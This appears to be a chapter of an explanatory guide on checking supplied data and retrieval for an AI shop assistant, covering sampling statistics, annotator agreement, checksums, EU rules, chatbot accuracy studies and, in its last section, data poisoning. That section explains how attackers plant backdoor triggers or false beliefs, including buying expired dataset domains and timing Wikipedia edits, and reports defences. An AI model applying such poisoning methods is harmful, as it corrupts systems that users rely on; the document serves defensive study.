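The supplier's 330 kg record would have done no harm if the shop had caught it when the data arrived. If this supplier sends records for 10,000 products, including 200 ladders, the shop can agree with the supplier on what the records must contain, use software to find the obvious faults, and have people check a sample of the rest, since it can't compare every figure with a label. A developer who buys labelled examples to train a model can follow much the same procedure.

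### Write a specification

A specification states what each field must contain, how many errors the buyer will tolerate and how old the information may be. Part of the one for ladders might look like this:

| Field | Required form | Records that may be wrong | Maximum age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load limit | Number and "kg" in the same cell, copied from the label | None | 12 months |
| Price | Amount and currency | 0.5% | 1 day |
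| Colour | A word from an agreed list | 2% | 24 months |

A unit is less likely to get lost at import if it is in the same cell as the number. *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies, warns that data are hard to interpret correctly without metadata (information about their structure, purpose and collection). The specification should also define how to record a missing value. If the supplier writes "not known" instead of leaving a blank, the shop can tell its assistant to refer the customer to the label.

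### Ask where the figures come from

*Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) lists what data suppliers could tell their customers, including the type of data, the quality checks they ran and the gaps they know about. The shop should also ask how the supplier obtained each load limit. A figure from a scanned sheet may have a misread digit, and one from an American catalogue may be in pounds. If the supplier copied its figures from another shop's website, that website can't serve as an independent check.

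The answers belong in an origin record, also called provenance. Google Cloud describes this as a tamper-proof record of where something came from and how it has changed, and says it is hard to decide how much detail to keep. One entry for the whole file is enough for colours, but each load limit should have its own source and date.

### Run automatic checks

Software can test all 10,000 records in seconds. These are the results for the ladder if the supplier typed "330 kg" instead of "330 lb":

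| Check | Rule | Result for the ladder |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Every load limit includes "kg" | Passes |
| Range | A ladder's limit is between 50 and 250 kg | Fails |
| Duplicates | Each product number occurs once | Passes |
| Contradictions | Limits in kilograms and pounds describe the same weight | Fails if the record gives both |
| Change | The limit matches the one in the last delivery | Fails if the earlier record was right |

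The range check is the simplest check that catches this error, but it misses similar ones. A step stool rated for 150 lb (68 kg) would be listed as 150 kg and pass. Comparing the data with the last delivery would catch both errors and show that both figures had risen by a factor of about 2.2, the number of pounds in a kilogram. The shop should run the checks on the supplier's file and again after import, in case its own software introduces an error.

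Near-duplicate records can differ in formatting, abbreviations or small errors, so the NSA recommends approximate matching to find them. The software should flag such pairs for a person to examine rather than merge them, in case they describe different products.

### Check a random sample

Plausible errors pass automatic checks, so somebody has to compare some of the records with an independent source, such as the labels. The shop must draw these records at random from the whole delivery, because the supplier may choose only its best work.

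Suppose the shop checks 300 random records and finds no errors. If a share p of all the records were wrong, the chance of such a clean sample would be

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

With p = 1%, this is about 4.9%. A sample with no errors would therefore be unlikely if 1% or more of the records were wrong, so the shop can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 1%. For a sample of n records with no errors, the upper limit at that confidence level is roughly 3/n. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommend the same formula to surgeons who report no complications, provided n is above 30.

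(The Wilson interval would put the upper limit for this sample at about 1.3%. It is a two-sided interval, which leaves a 2.5% risk above its upper limit, while the 3/n rule leaves 5%.)

Accepting a delivery only if 300 records contain no error is hard on good suppliers. If just 0.2% of a supplier's records are wrong, the shop will still find at least one error 45% of the time. It can make this less likely by checking more records and allowing a few errors. Under each of these plans, a delivery in which 1% of the records are wrong has about a 5% chance of passing:

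| Records checked | Errors allowed | Chance of rejecting a delivery with 0.2% errors |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 45% |
| 475 | 1 | 25% |
| 630 | 2 | 13% |

The arithmetic holds only if the person checking catches every error. If checkers miss one error in five, finding no errors in a sample of 300 shows only that the true error rate is below about 1.25%.

### Check dangerous fields separately

A dataset with a low overall error rate can still have a dangerously high error rate for one type of record. Suppose a dataset of 10,000 records includes 200 ladders, 20 of which have the wrong load limit, and every other record is correct. Only 0.2% of all records are wrong, but 10% of the ladders have the wrong load limit. A random sample of 300 records would include about six ladders and would miss all 20 errors more than half the time.

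The shop should therefore sample the ladders separately, or check them all. Even an error rate of 1% would mean two ladders with the wrong load limit, and a random sample of 100 ladders would miss both about a quarter of the time.

### Measure agreement between annotators

Some supplied data consist of human judgements. The shop might buy a set of customer questions that annotators have marked as "safety" or "other", to teach its assistant when to apply the stricter rule for abstaining. There is no label on a ladder to settle these cases, so buyers often ask whether two annotators agree. Here two annotators, A and B, have marked the same 100 questions:

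| | B: safety | B: other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: safety** | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| **A: other** | 10 | 75 | 85 |
| **Total** | 20 | 80 | 100 |

They agree on 85 questions, but two people who mostly answer "other" will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. *Inter-Coder Agreement in One-to-Many Classification* gives the formula

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) ÷ (1 − Pₑ)

where Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Chance agreement is the probability that both would say "safety" plus the probability that both would say "other" if each kept to their own overall proportions:

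Pₑ = 0.15 × 0.20 + 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.71

κ = (0.85 − 0.71) ÷ (1 − 0.71) ≈ 0.48

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. A common scale describes 0.41 to 0.60 as "moderate", although *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures*, a medical study that uses it, calls the scale's categories arbitrary.

Kappa also depends heavily on how common each category is. If A and B had each marked only two questions as "safety", with one in common, they would agree on 98 out of 100 questions, but kappa would be only 0.49. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against comparing kappa values across studies. The shop should also look at the table of answers, especially at how often the annotators disagree about safety questions.

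Two annotators can agree on every label and still be wrong. If their instructions define a safety question as one that mentions an injury, both may mark "Can two people stand on this ladder?" as "other". They may also have relied on the same faulty source or the same chatbot. To detect shared mistakes, the buyer can mix in questions that an expert has already marked and compare each annotator's answers with the expert's.

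### Accept, repair or reject

If the sample meets the specification, the shop accepts the delivery and corrects any errors it found. If the sample fails, the next step depends on whether the errors have a common cause. When they all come from one American manufacturer's list, the supplier can correct that list, and the shop can check every record from it. Errors with no obvious pattern are a better reason to reject the whole file. After a repair, the shop needs a new random sample, because the supplier may have corrected only the records the shop complained about.

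The supplier must also correct its own database. Otherwise the next update will overwrite the shop's 150 kg with 330 kg again.

The shop should check each update by sampling the changed records separately. If an update changes 500 of the 10,000 records, a random sample of 300 from the whole file will include only about 15 changed ones.

The NSA advises operators to watch for data drift, a change over time in the data a system receives. It suggests that gradual changes usually indicate drift, while abrupt ones more likely indicate an attack. But one of its examples of drift, a field that switches from miles to kilometres, would be an abrupt change. If many load limits suddenly double in a data delivery, the shop should hold the delivery back and ask the supplier about units before suspecting sabotage.

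### Checksums and signatures

A checksum is a short code calculated from the contents of a file. With the secure kind, called a cryptographic hash, changing "150" to "160" produces a completely different code. If the supplier sends the code separately, the shop can recalculate it to check whether the file changed on the way. The same comparison can reveal that somebody altered a download after its publisher listed it, which is one way to poison data.

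A digital signature also shows who vouched for the file. The supplier creates it with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this file. The NSA recommends signing the original data, having anyone who revises the data sign the new version, and keeping a log that people can add to but not edit.

Neither method would catch the supplier's mistake. If an employee typed "330 kg" before the supplier signed the file, the checksum and the signature would both be valid, because the data didn't change afterwards. The NSA similarly warns in its guidance that content credentials, which are signed details of a file's origin and edits, don't by themselves show whether the content is "true".

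Signatures help identify who made an error. If the signed file lists "330 lb" but the shop's database lists "330 kg", the error came from the shop's own software.

### What the security agencies recommend

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, announced the joint guidance in May 2025 (*New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released*, 2025). It wrote the guidance with the NSA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, mainly for government bodies, defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure. The guidance is not legally binding. The law firm Alston & Bird (2025) suggests that companies respond by auditing their existing AI projects.

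The agencies tell buyers to verify, as far as possible, that a dataset is free of malicious or inaccurate material before using it. They also urge buyers to consider requiring a formal certificate that the data contain nothing *known* to be compromised. A supplier who hadn't noticed the unit error could honestly sign such a certificate, so it can't replace checking a sample of the data.

The guidance suggests trusting an item collected from the web only if it appears on many different sites, since an attacker would then have to alter many of them. This protects less well against honest mistakes, because one supplier can pass the same mistake on to many sites.

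### The EU's rules for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act sets legal requirements for data used in high-risk AI systems, which include some used in recruitment and critical infrastructure. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, requires training, validation and testing data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" for the system's purpose. Developers must also have suitable procedures for matters such as the data's origin, labelling and gaps. The act's preamble, reproduced in part in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 67*, makes clear that the quality requirement includes labels.

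The article sets no maximum error rate, so a developer still has to choose one and justify it. If a high-risk system doesn't involve training a model, the data rules apply only to its test data.

These duties have not yet taken effect. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems with a high-risk use listed in the act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. Most systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

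The shop's assistant is probably not a high-risk system. Article 10 also doesn't mention records that a finished system looks up to answer a customer's question, and the 330 kg figure came from such a record.

### Cost and suppliers' objections

If comparing a record with the product's label takes five minutes, checking 300 random records takes 25 hours and checking all 200 ladders takes almost 17 more. A small shop that doesn't have time for both should check the ladders first, because a mistake about a ladder is more likely to hurt someone than a wrong colour is.

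Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, the developer of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies components or services for it must agree in writing on the information the developer needs to comply. The 2026 regulation added fines for breaking this rule. Schnurr, who treats data suppliers as covered, warns that they may face many broad requests and fear for their trade secrets, and that some might stop serving developers of high-risk systems, including those in medicine. Schnurr wrote his paper for CERRE, a think tank, with support or input from members including Microsoft, which supplies AI services to other companies.

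Schnurr proposes that suppliers should have to answer only requests tied to a specific legal duty. They could publish general information once for all customers and share sensitive details under a confidentiality agreement, or let a trusted third party verify them. He also recommends that suppliers announce important changes without being asked. A short notice that a column had switched to pounds would help the shop more than a long description of the supplier's quality procedures.

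Schnurr would limit the duty to suppliers who have a direct contract with the developer about the high-risk system. Those suppliers would obtain information from their own suppliers. This is easier to organise, but a warning about units could get lost at any step between the manufacturer and the buyer.

The shop can check the supplier's figures against a ladder's label without knowing anyone's trade secrets. If the supplier won't explain how it collects its figures, the shop can still insist on a contract that lets it test each delivery and return any that fail.

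## Mistakes in finding and reading sources

The assistant could tell a customer that the ladder holds 170 kg, which is the limit for a similar ladder, even if every record in the shop's database matched its label. In that case, the system found the wrong record or misread the right one, without anyone supplying bad data or planting a false page.

A typical system rewrites the question as a search query, searches, ranks the results, cuts the pages into passages and has the model write an answer. A company that searches its own documents usually cuts them up in advance. Small risks add up over these five steps. If each step works 95% of the time, independently of the others, all five work only about 77% of the time (0.95⁵).

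### Rewriting the question

A rewritten query can omit a detail that the answer depends on. Many UK benefits differ between England, Wales, Scotland and Northern Ireland, so if a search about maternity grants leaves out "in Scotland", it may return rules that don't apply there. The ODI, a British institute that promotes open data, found that the open model Qwen3-32B wrongly described the Sure Start Maternity Grant as available in Scotland. A model can also make this mistake without searching, so the answer alone doesn't show which step failed.

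A query can also contain a false assumption. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested AI research tools for lawyers. One question wrongly assumed that Justice Ginsburg had not joined the US Supreme Court decision that legalised same-sex marriage. Ask Practical Law AI, a Thomson Reuters product, didn't correct the mistake and added more false information about the case. A search based on a false assumption still returns plenty of text about the right subject, which can make the assumption look sound.

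### Searching and ranking

Search software can look for the words of a query or compare meanings. To compare meanings, a program called an embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, giving similar lists to texts with similar meanings. A common measure of how close two lists are is

cos(q, d) = (q · d) ÷ (|q| × |d|)

where q is the list for the query and d the list for a passage. To get q · d, the software multiplies each number in one list by its counterpart in the other and adds up the results. |q| is the square root of the sum of the squares of the numbers in q. The passages with the highest values come first.

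A crude version, with a 1 for each word a text contains and a 0 for each word it lacks, shows how the wrong ladder can win. The query here is "A40 ladder load limit":

| Heading of the passage | Words in common | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| A41 ladder load limit | ladder, load, limit | 3 ÷ (2 × 2) = 0.75 |
| A40 ladder maximum weight | A40, ladder | 2 ÷ (2 × 2) = 0.5 |

A good embedding model would give "load limit" and "maximum weight" similar numbers, since they mean much the same. But it might also give A40 and A41 nearly identical numbers, because the two names appear in similar sentences. The shop can avoid mixing them up by requiring an exact match on the product number before comparing anything else.

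Similarity also says little about whether a text is still valid. In another example from Magesh and colleagues, LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI applied the "undue burden" standard for abortion laws from the case *Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. The *Casey* judgment is an excellent match for a question about that standard, and it can't mention its own reversal 30 years later. The search system has to get that information from somewhere else, such as a list of overruled cases. (The researchers tried this question before the main test and did not count it in their results.)

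### Cutting pages into passages

When software splits a page into passages, a sentence can be separated from the heading or condition that limits it. A product sheet might begin a section with "With the wall bracket fitted" and give a load limit of 170 kg several lines later. If the passage starts below the first line, the model receives the 170 kg limit but not the condition that the bracket must be fitted.

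Which?, a British consumer organisation, found that Google's AI Overviews and Meta's assistant gave wrong answers about leaving a broadband contract when the provider doesn't deliver the speeds it promised. The answers stated that customers could leave any contract without a penalty, but they can do so only if their provider has signed up to an arrangement that allows it. This condition may have been lost when software split the source page into passages, or the model may have dropped it to keep the answer short. The company running the assistant could find out which happened by checking its saved passages, but an outside tester sees only the answer.

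Satire can lose its context in the same way. A satirical site may be labeled as satire only in its logo or on a separate page, so a paragraph taken from one of its articles would not include the label. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that some chatbot answers in a 2025 study by public broadcasters presented satire or opinion as fact.

Giving the model more text helps only up to a point. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured how often retrieved text contained enough information to answer a question in *Sufficient Context*. The share rose modestly when they raised the text limit from 2,000 to 6,000 tokens, and hardly at all between 6,000 and 10,000.

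### Citations that do not support the answer

In a study led by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, 22 public media organisations in 18 countries assessed how four AI assistants answered questions about the news in 14 languages (EBU, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, 2025). They found at least one significant problem in 45% of responses. Significant problems with sources were the most common, affecting 31% of responses. Major factual errors, such as invented details or outdated information, affected 20%, according to *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report*.

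Tech Brew's *News summaries from AI chatbots have major accuracy problems* (2025) gives the results for each assistant:

| Assistant | Any significant problem | Problem with sources |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

Gemini accounts for much of the total. On average, about 34% of the other three assistants' answers had a significant problem of any kind, and 18% had problems with sources. The last column also includes answers that gave no source, which are hard to check but may be true.

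In one of the factual errors, Perplexity described surrogacy as illegal in the Czech Republic, where it is unregulated. A model could make this mistake even with an accurate source, because a statement that the law makes no provision for surrogacy is easy to misread as a ban.

The assistants had already improved somewhat by then. In December 2024, 45 BBC journalists assessed answers to 100 news questions and found significant problems in 51% of the answers, according to The Decoder's *AI assistants fail basic fact-checking in BBC news study*. The comparable figure in the later study was 37%, according to ASIS International. Companies have since replaced the models tested in both studies.

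More recent evidence suggests that citations remain a poor guide to accuracy. According to The Straits Times, Forum AI said of its May 2026 study that the most professional-looking answers, with the strongest-looking citations, were also the most likely to contain buried factual errors. This may be because such answers are longer and contain more claims that could be wrong.

A model may cite a real source for something the source doesn't say. In the legal test, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research attributed a statement about deadlines to a nonexistent paragraph of the US bankruptcy rules. A model may also misjudge what a text implies. Researchers at University College London asked leading models whether new evidence supported or contradicted established claims about the climate. Even the strongest were right only 71% to 77% of the time, compared with about 90% for models answering straightforward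 climate questions, according to IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims*.

### When the passages do not settle the question

Joren and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, wanted to separate errors in finding information from errors in using it. They call a context sufficient if it allows a plausible, definite answer to the question. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to tell which country Ali lives in, because Texas also has a Paris. Adding that he took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient.

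Passages that contradict each other are not enough to answer a question unless something in them resolves the conflict. If one page gives the ladder's limit as 150 kg and another as 170 kg, a product number or a date may show which one applies. Without such a detail, the assistant should report both figures or decline to answer.

The definition doesn't require the answer to be true. The supplier's record of 330 kg would count as sufficient, since it plainly answers the question. Software can therefore apply the test while a system is running, when nobody has the right answer to compare against, but can't use it to detect faulty data.

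The researchers used Gemini 1.5 Pro to classify whether the passages supplied with a question were sufficient to answer it. Its classifications matched human judgements in 93% of 115 difficult cases. The researchers then applied it to three sets of questions, including Musique, whose questions require combining two to four facts. It classified the passages as insufficient in 55.4% of the Musique cases.

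Retrieval increased the share of right answers on Musique, a question-answering benchmark. But when the context did not contain enough information to answer the question, the large models tested (Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5) often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. Smaller models often answered wrongly or abstained even when the context was sufficient, so better search alone would not have fixed these failures.

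A passage that mentions the ladder but not its load limit may be worse than no passage. The model may mistake any other numbers in it, such as the ladder's height and weight, for the limit. The passage may also make the product seem familiar, which could stop the model from declining to answer. A recognised name had that effect in Anthropic's experiments, but they did not involve retrieved pages, so this second risk is only a guess.

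Abstaining whenever the context is insufficient would also discard many correct answers. The leading models answered correctly 35% to 62% of the time with insufficient context. Many correct answers remained after the researchers excluded questions that the models could answer without any passages. An incomplete passage can evidently supply one missing fact while the rest comes from the model's training.

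All these models date from 2024, so the percentages are historical. The shop can still apply the definition to its own saved passages to see how often its search finds enough information.

### When a passage contradicts what the model learned

A model has no separate step in which it compares a passage with its training and chooses between them. The probability of each token depends on the text in the context and on the internal numbers that training left behind. A simplified calculation shows how the two can compete:

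odds after reading = odds from training × strength of the passage

A model can state a legal rule that a court has replaced, even after reading a passage that supports the new rule, because thousands of training texts repeat the old one. If training alone gives the old rule a probability of 95% and the new one 5%, the odds are 19 to 1 for the old rule. A passage that makes the odds of the new rule 10 times higher changes them to 19 to 10, so the model still states the old rule about 66% of the time.

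For an obscure ladder, after training, a model may give 150 kg and 170 kg equal probability. The same factor of 10 then raises the probability of the figure in the passage to about 91%, even if the passage describes another ladder. Real models don't explicitly do this calculation, and how much a passage affects the answer depends on its wording and position.

Magesh and colleagues suggest that something similar may happen in law. A model may have seen far more text about a general rule than about an exception, so it may follow its training even when the retrieved text states the exception. Joren and colleagues describe other researchers' experiments on such conflicts. One team replaced a name in a passage with a wrong one, or had a model write a passage supporting a false answer. Another took questions that a model answered correctly without documents and found that changes to the retrieved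 text could disrupt its answers.

Neither the supplied passage nor the model's training should always take priority. The passage usually should on who holds an office, since the office may have changed hands after training ended. But if a typing error gives a ladder's load limit as 1,500 kg, the model's general knowledge of ladders should at least lead it to flag the figure as doubtful. The shop should therefore restrict its assistant to the supplied documents only for fields the shop has checked.

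### The same 22 questions every day

Answers also change from one day to the next, which most tests can't detect. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026, describes a test for such changes. For ten weeks from mid-July, the charity asked Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok the same 22 questions every day, which would make 7,700 answers. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

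Full Fact's staff graded answers by hand on factuality, transparency about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency, and civic responsibility, including balance on questions important to democracy. Many answers were reliable, and no model repeated the central falsehoods behind the more sensitive questions. The recurring faults were outdated facts, rules for one part of the UK presented as if they applied everywhere, and inconsistent attribution, and one model abandoned a coherent answer.

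TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish report on the test, gives these examples:

| Question | Wrong answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the UK's prime minister? (15 September) | Keir Starmer (DeepSeek) | Andy Burnham, since July |
| How much money do asylum seekers get a week? | £8.86 (Gemini and Claude, in some answers) | £9.95, since June 2025 |
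| When did England last win a major football trophy? | 2022 (several models, on some days) | 2025 |
| How many migrants arrived by small boat in the first half of 2026? | 12,210 (Gemini, 4 August) | 11,884 |

The first three wrong answers had once been correct. They may have come from old pages, or from training if the model didn't search, and an outside tester can't easily tell which. The football question shows why Full Fact repeats its questions. Some models answered 2025 on some days and 2022 on others, so a test on a single day could have missed the error.

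Gemini's figure for small boats came from reading accurate sources badly. The reported total for the year was 14,526, and 2,316 people had arrived in July. Gemini subtracted one from the other:

14,526 − 2,316 = 12,210

The subtraction is correct, but the total ran to 1 August, so the result covers January to June plus one day in August. *Channel crossings by migrants down 41% in first half of 2026* (Jones and Thompson, 2026) gives the Home Office's own figure for the six months, 11,884. If the official figures are consistent, the difference of 326 is the number who arrived on 1 August.

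The 2.7% error is hard to catch because both of Gemini's numbers appear in the sources and the subtraction is correct. A reader would notice the mistake only by checking the dates. Gemini could have avoided it by looking for the published half-year total instead of calculating one.

With 22 questions, the test is much better evidence of how stable chatbots' answers are than of how often they are wrong in general. Full Fact's chief executive, Chris Morris, said the chatbots gave correct and outdated answers in the same confident tone. He urged companies to make their models check live, authoritative sources for facts that change. OpenAI replied that its newer models continue to reduce errors.

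An earlier trial by the charity in 2026 drew stronger objections after models made dozens of major errors when assessing false claims. Google told Full Fact that the charity had used outdated Gemini models through a developer channel, and that the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims when Google retested them. OpenAI said testing through an API did not reproduce the usual ChatGPT experience. Search features can differ between a product and its API, so these objections matter a great deal for errors that a fresh search would prevent.

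### When retrieval reduces errors

The legal test compared GPT-4, a general chatbot model, with tools that search for sources. Companies had promoted such tools as a solution to invented cases, and LexisNexis had promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Magesh and colleagues wrote more than 200 questions, registered their plan in advance so that they couldn't adjust it to suit the results, and checked every answer by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or cited a source that didn't support it.

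The specialist tools hallucinated less than GPT-4, but still did so 17% to 33% of the time. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately. Westlaw's tool answered 42% accurately and hallucinated nearly twice as often as the other two, while Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to more than 60%. These results are from 2024, and the products have since changed. The newer tests based on Harvey's legal tasks check work against source documents, so at best they only partly replace a test of legal search.

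Legal questions are hard for retrieval because the answer may depend on several court judgments, the place and the date. Which? tested AI assistants on 15 personal finance questions and found that they did better when the answer was easy to find online (*Can AI answer your money questions?*). The state pension amount was one of the three highest-scoring topics. Retrieval helps most with questions like this, where a current page states the answer plainly and the model's memory may be out of date.

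Whether it helps a particular system depends on how often the search succeeds and what the model does when it fails. With retrieval, the share of questions answered wrongly is

s × w₁ + (1 − s) × w₂

where s is the share of questions for which the search finds enough information, w₁ is the error rate on those questions, and w₂ is the error rate on the rest. Suppose the shop's assistant answers 20% of questions wrongly without search, 3% when the passages are sufficient and 40% when they are not. Search then reduces the number of wrong answers only if it finds enough for more than about 54% of questions.

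If the shop can get the assistant to abstain more often when the passages are insufficient, so that w₂ falls from 40% to 10%, search reduces errors no matter how rarely it succeeds. For load limits, this may be quicker than getting a better search engine. The shop can measure all four numbers using its own customers' questions.

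## Deliberately corrupted training data

Suppose the shop's model always gives 200 kg as the ladder's maximum load, even without any supplied passages. It probably learned the figure in training. Many websites may have copied an honest mistake, or somebody may have spread the figure on purpose. Data poisoning means deliberately placing false or harmful material in a model's training data.

Some attackers want to plant a hidden trigger, also called a backdoor. The model behaves normally until a particular string appears in its context, then does something the attacker chose. Others want to plant a false belief that appears in ordinary answers, so that the model answers 200 kg to every customer who asks about the ladder. ("Belief" here means a model's tendency to rate one statement as more probable than another.) The shop can find a false belief by asking the model about the right subject,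 but it would almost certainly miss a trigger because only the attacker knows what to type.

### How outside text gets into a training set

Anyone can publish a web page or edit Wikipedia, and developers gather such text for pretraining. But a crawler may never visit a new page, and a filter may discard it. Anthropic considers this the attacker's main obstacle. An attacker who was sure of getting one page into a training set could easily add more false text by making that page longer.

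*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examines ways to corrupt training data taken from the web. Some large image datasets contain only captions and web addresses, and each user downloads the pictures from those addresses. The pictures can change between listing and download. If a website's owner lets its domain expire, a stranger can buy the domain and put different pictures at the listed addresses.

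The researchers examined ten such datasets and found that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the images in any of them for less than $60 a year. One dataset was already vulnerable on the day of its release, because collecting it had taken nearly a year and some domains had expired in the meantime. In a local test, replacing 1,000 of about 400 million images made an image-recognition model mislabel a chosen picture 60% of the time.

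Wikipedia has a similar weakness. Volunteers often remove vandalism within minutes, but developers train on periodic copies of the encyclopedia, and a copy made before the correction keeps the false text. Carlini and colleagues estimated that well-timed edits could have altered 6.5% of the articles in an English copy. Most of the other language editions they examined were more exposed. The researchers made no edits, and they expect that bans and limits on editing would keep a real attacker far below 6.5%.

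### Defences against altered downloads

A checksum for each picture lets users discard any file that has changed since it was listed. Six of the ten datasets adopted this defence, and the researchers added the check to the most popular download program. But a strict check also rejects images with harmless changes. Of the 3.3 million images in a 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million of those were identical to the originals. Most of the others had probably just been resized or saved in another format.

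For Wikipedia, the researchers proposed copying articles in random order, or holding each copy back while trusted editors correct it. According to their figures, volunteers reverse about 50% of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, so waiting a day would keep out many more bad edits.

Neither defence would stop someone from publishing a false load limit on their own website and leaving it there. A general web archive such as Common Crawl has no trusted earlier version to compare with, and no editor reviews the changes.

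### The 250-document study

In October 2025 a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published the largest poisoning experiment up to that time in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). The team trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught a model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

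The attack failed with 100 corrupted documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the standard amount of training gave the largest model more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The models produced normal text when the trigger was absent.

Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker needs a fixed percentage of the training text, often 0.1%. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain

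250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens

The table compares this fixed amount with a fixed share of 0.1%, using the standard 20 training tokens per parameter:

| Parameters | Training tokens | 250 documents as a share | Documents needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 23,800 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,300 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 154,800 |

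If an attacker had to corrupt 0.1% of the training data, larger training sets would be harder to attack. For 10 trillion tokens, the minimum that OpenAI reports for GPT-6 Astra, an attacker would need about 6 million documents of this length. Size gives no such protection if a fixed number of documents is enough. But nobody has shown that 250 documents would affect a model of that size, and Anthropic says it is unclear how far the pattern continues.

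Two smaller experiments had similar results. In one, a trigger made a model switch from English to German, and the attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. In the other, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success. Fine-tuning data often come from outside contractors, whom an attacker could join, though researchers have studied that route less.

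For a buyer worried about false answers, the study's main limitation is that it tested triggers that produce gibberish, which a customer would not mistake for a real answer such as a load limit. The researchers also did not test whether the triggers survive post-training.

### Why a false belief has competition

If a rare trigger phrase occurs only in the attacker's 250 documents, those documents are the model's only evidence of what follows it. Adding a billion clean pages doesn't change that, because none of them contains the phrase.

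A false claim about the capital of France, however, competes with every page that names Paris. Suppose a model simply reproduced the proportions in its training text. The probability of the false answer would then be

f ÷ (f + t)

where f is the number of false statements about the fact and t the number of true ones. With 250 false statements and 10,000 true ones, the result is about 2.4%. If the training set grows tenfold and the true statements grow with it, the result falls to 0.25%. For an obscure ladder with only ten true statements, 250 false ones would give 96%. So the 250-document result probably doesn't carry over to well-known facts, but an attacker may need very few pages for a fact that hardly anybody has written about.

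*Layer of Truth* (Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka, 2025) measured this competition in models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The researchers continued training finished models on statements about 52 facts, such as the year the First World War ended, and varied the share of false statements.

| False share of the statements | False answers afterwards |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5% to 9% |
| 50% | 27% to 33% |
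| 90% or 100% | Over 55% |

The abstract gives "over 55%" for the whole range from 50% to 100%, which doesn't match the result for 50%. The share of unclear answers changed little. The models mostly gave wrong answers in place of right ones, so a user would see no extra sign of doubt. The switch often came suddenly, after the preference had barely moved for a long stretch.

The share of false answers rose with the share of false statements in the extra training text, as the formula predicts, but stayed lower. One likely reason is that the models had already learned the true facts. Common, concrete facts shifted more than specialised ones, which fits the formula less well because every fact had the same mixture of true and false statements. A well-known fact may therefore be protected only by the number of true pages about it. The extra training text contained only these statements, whereas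 a real update would mix them with much other material.

### Medical misinformation

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) used an AI system to write false claims that could harm patients, then inserted them into The Pile, a large public collection of training text. In one experiment they replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with 2,000 articles containing vaccine misinformation. Harmful content in the model's output rose by 4.8%, according to the passage quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*.

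It is unclear from the passage whether the increase is relative or in percentage points. If 10% of the output had been harmful before, a relative increase would bring it to 10.5% and a percentage-point increase to 14.8%. Either way, the effect is much weaker than that of a trigger that reliably produces gibberish, although the articles contained more than twice as many tokens as the 250 documents. Competition from accurate medical text may explain part of the difference, but the two studies measured different things.

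NYU Langone, the hospital group where members of the team work, points out that common medical benchmarks did not reveal the damage. A model can answer exam questions as well as before and still repeat false claims about vaccines, because the exam may barely cover the poisoned subject.

Alber and colleagues also built a filter that uses a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships such as which drug treats which disease. The filter extracts medical claims from a model's answer and looks for them in the graph. Because it checks answers rather than training text, it can also catch false claims that the model guessed. In a simulation, it caught 91.9% of the harmful content.

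Its F1 score, which combines the share of harmful content caught with the share of warnings that were right, was 85.7%. Together the two figures imply that the share of right warnings was

(0.857 × 0.919) ÷ (2 × 0.919 − 0.857) ≈ 0.80

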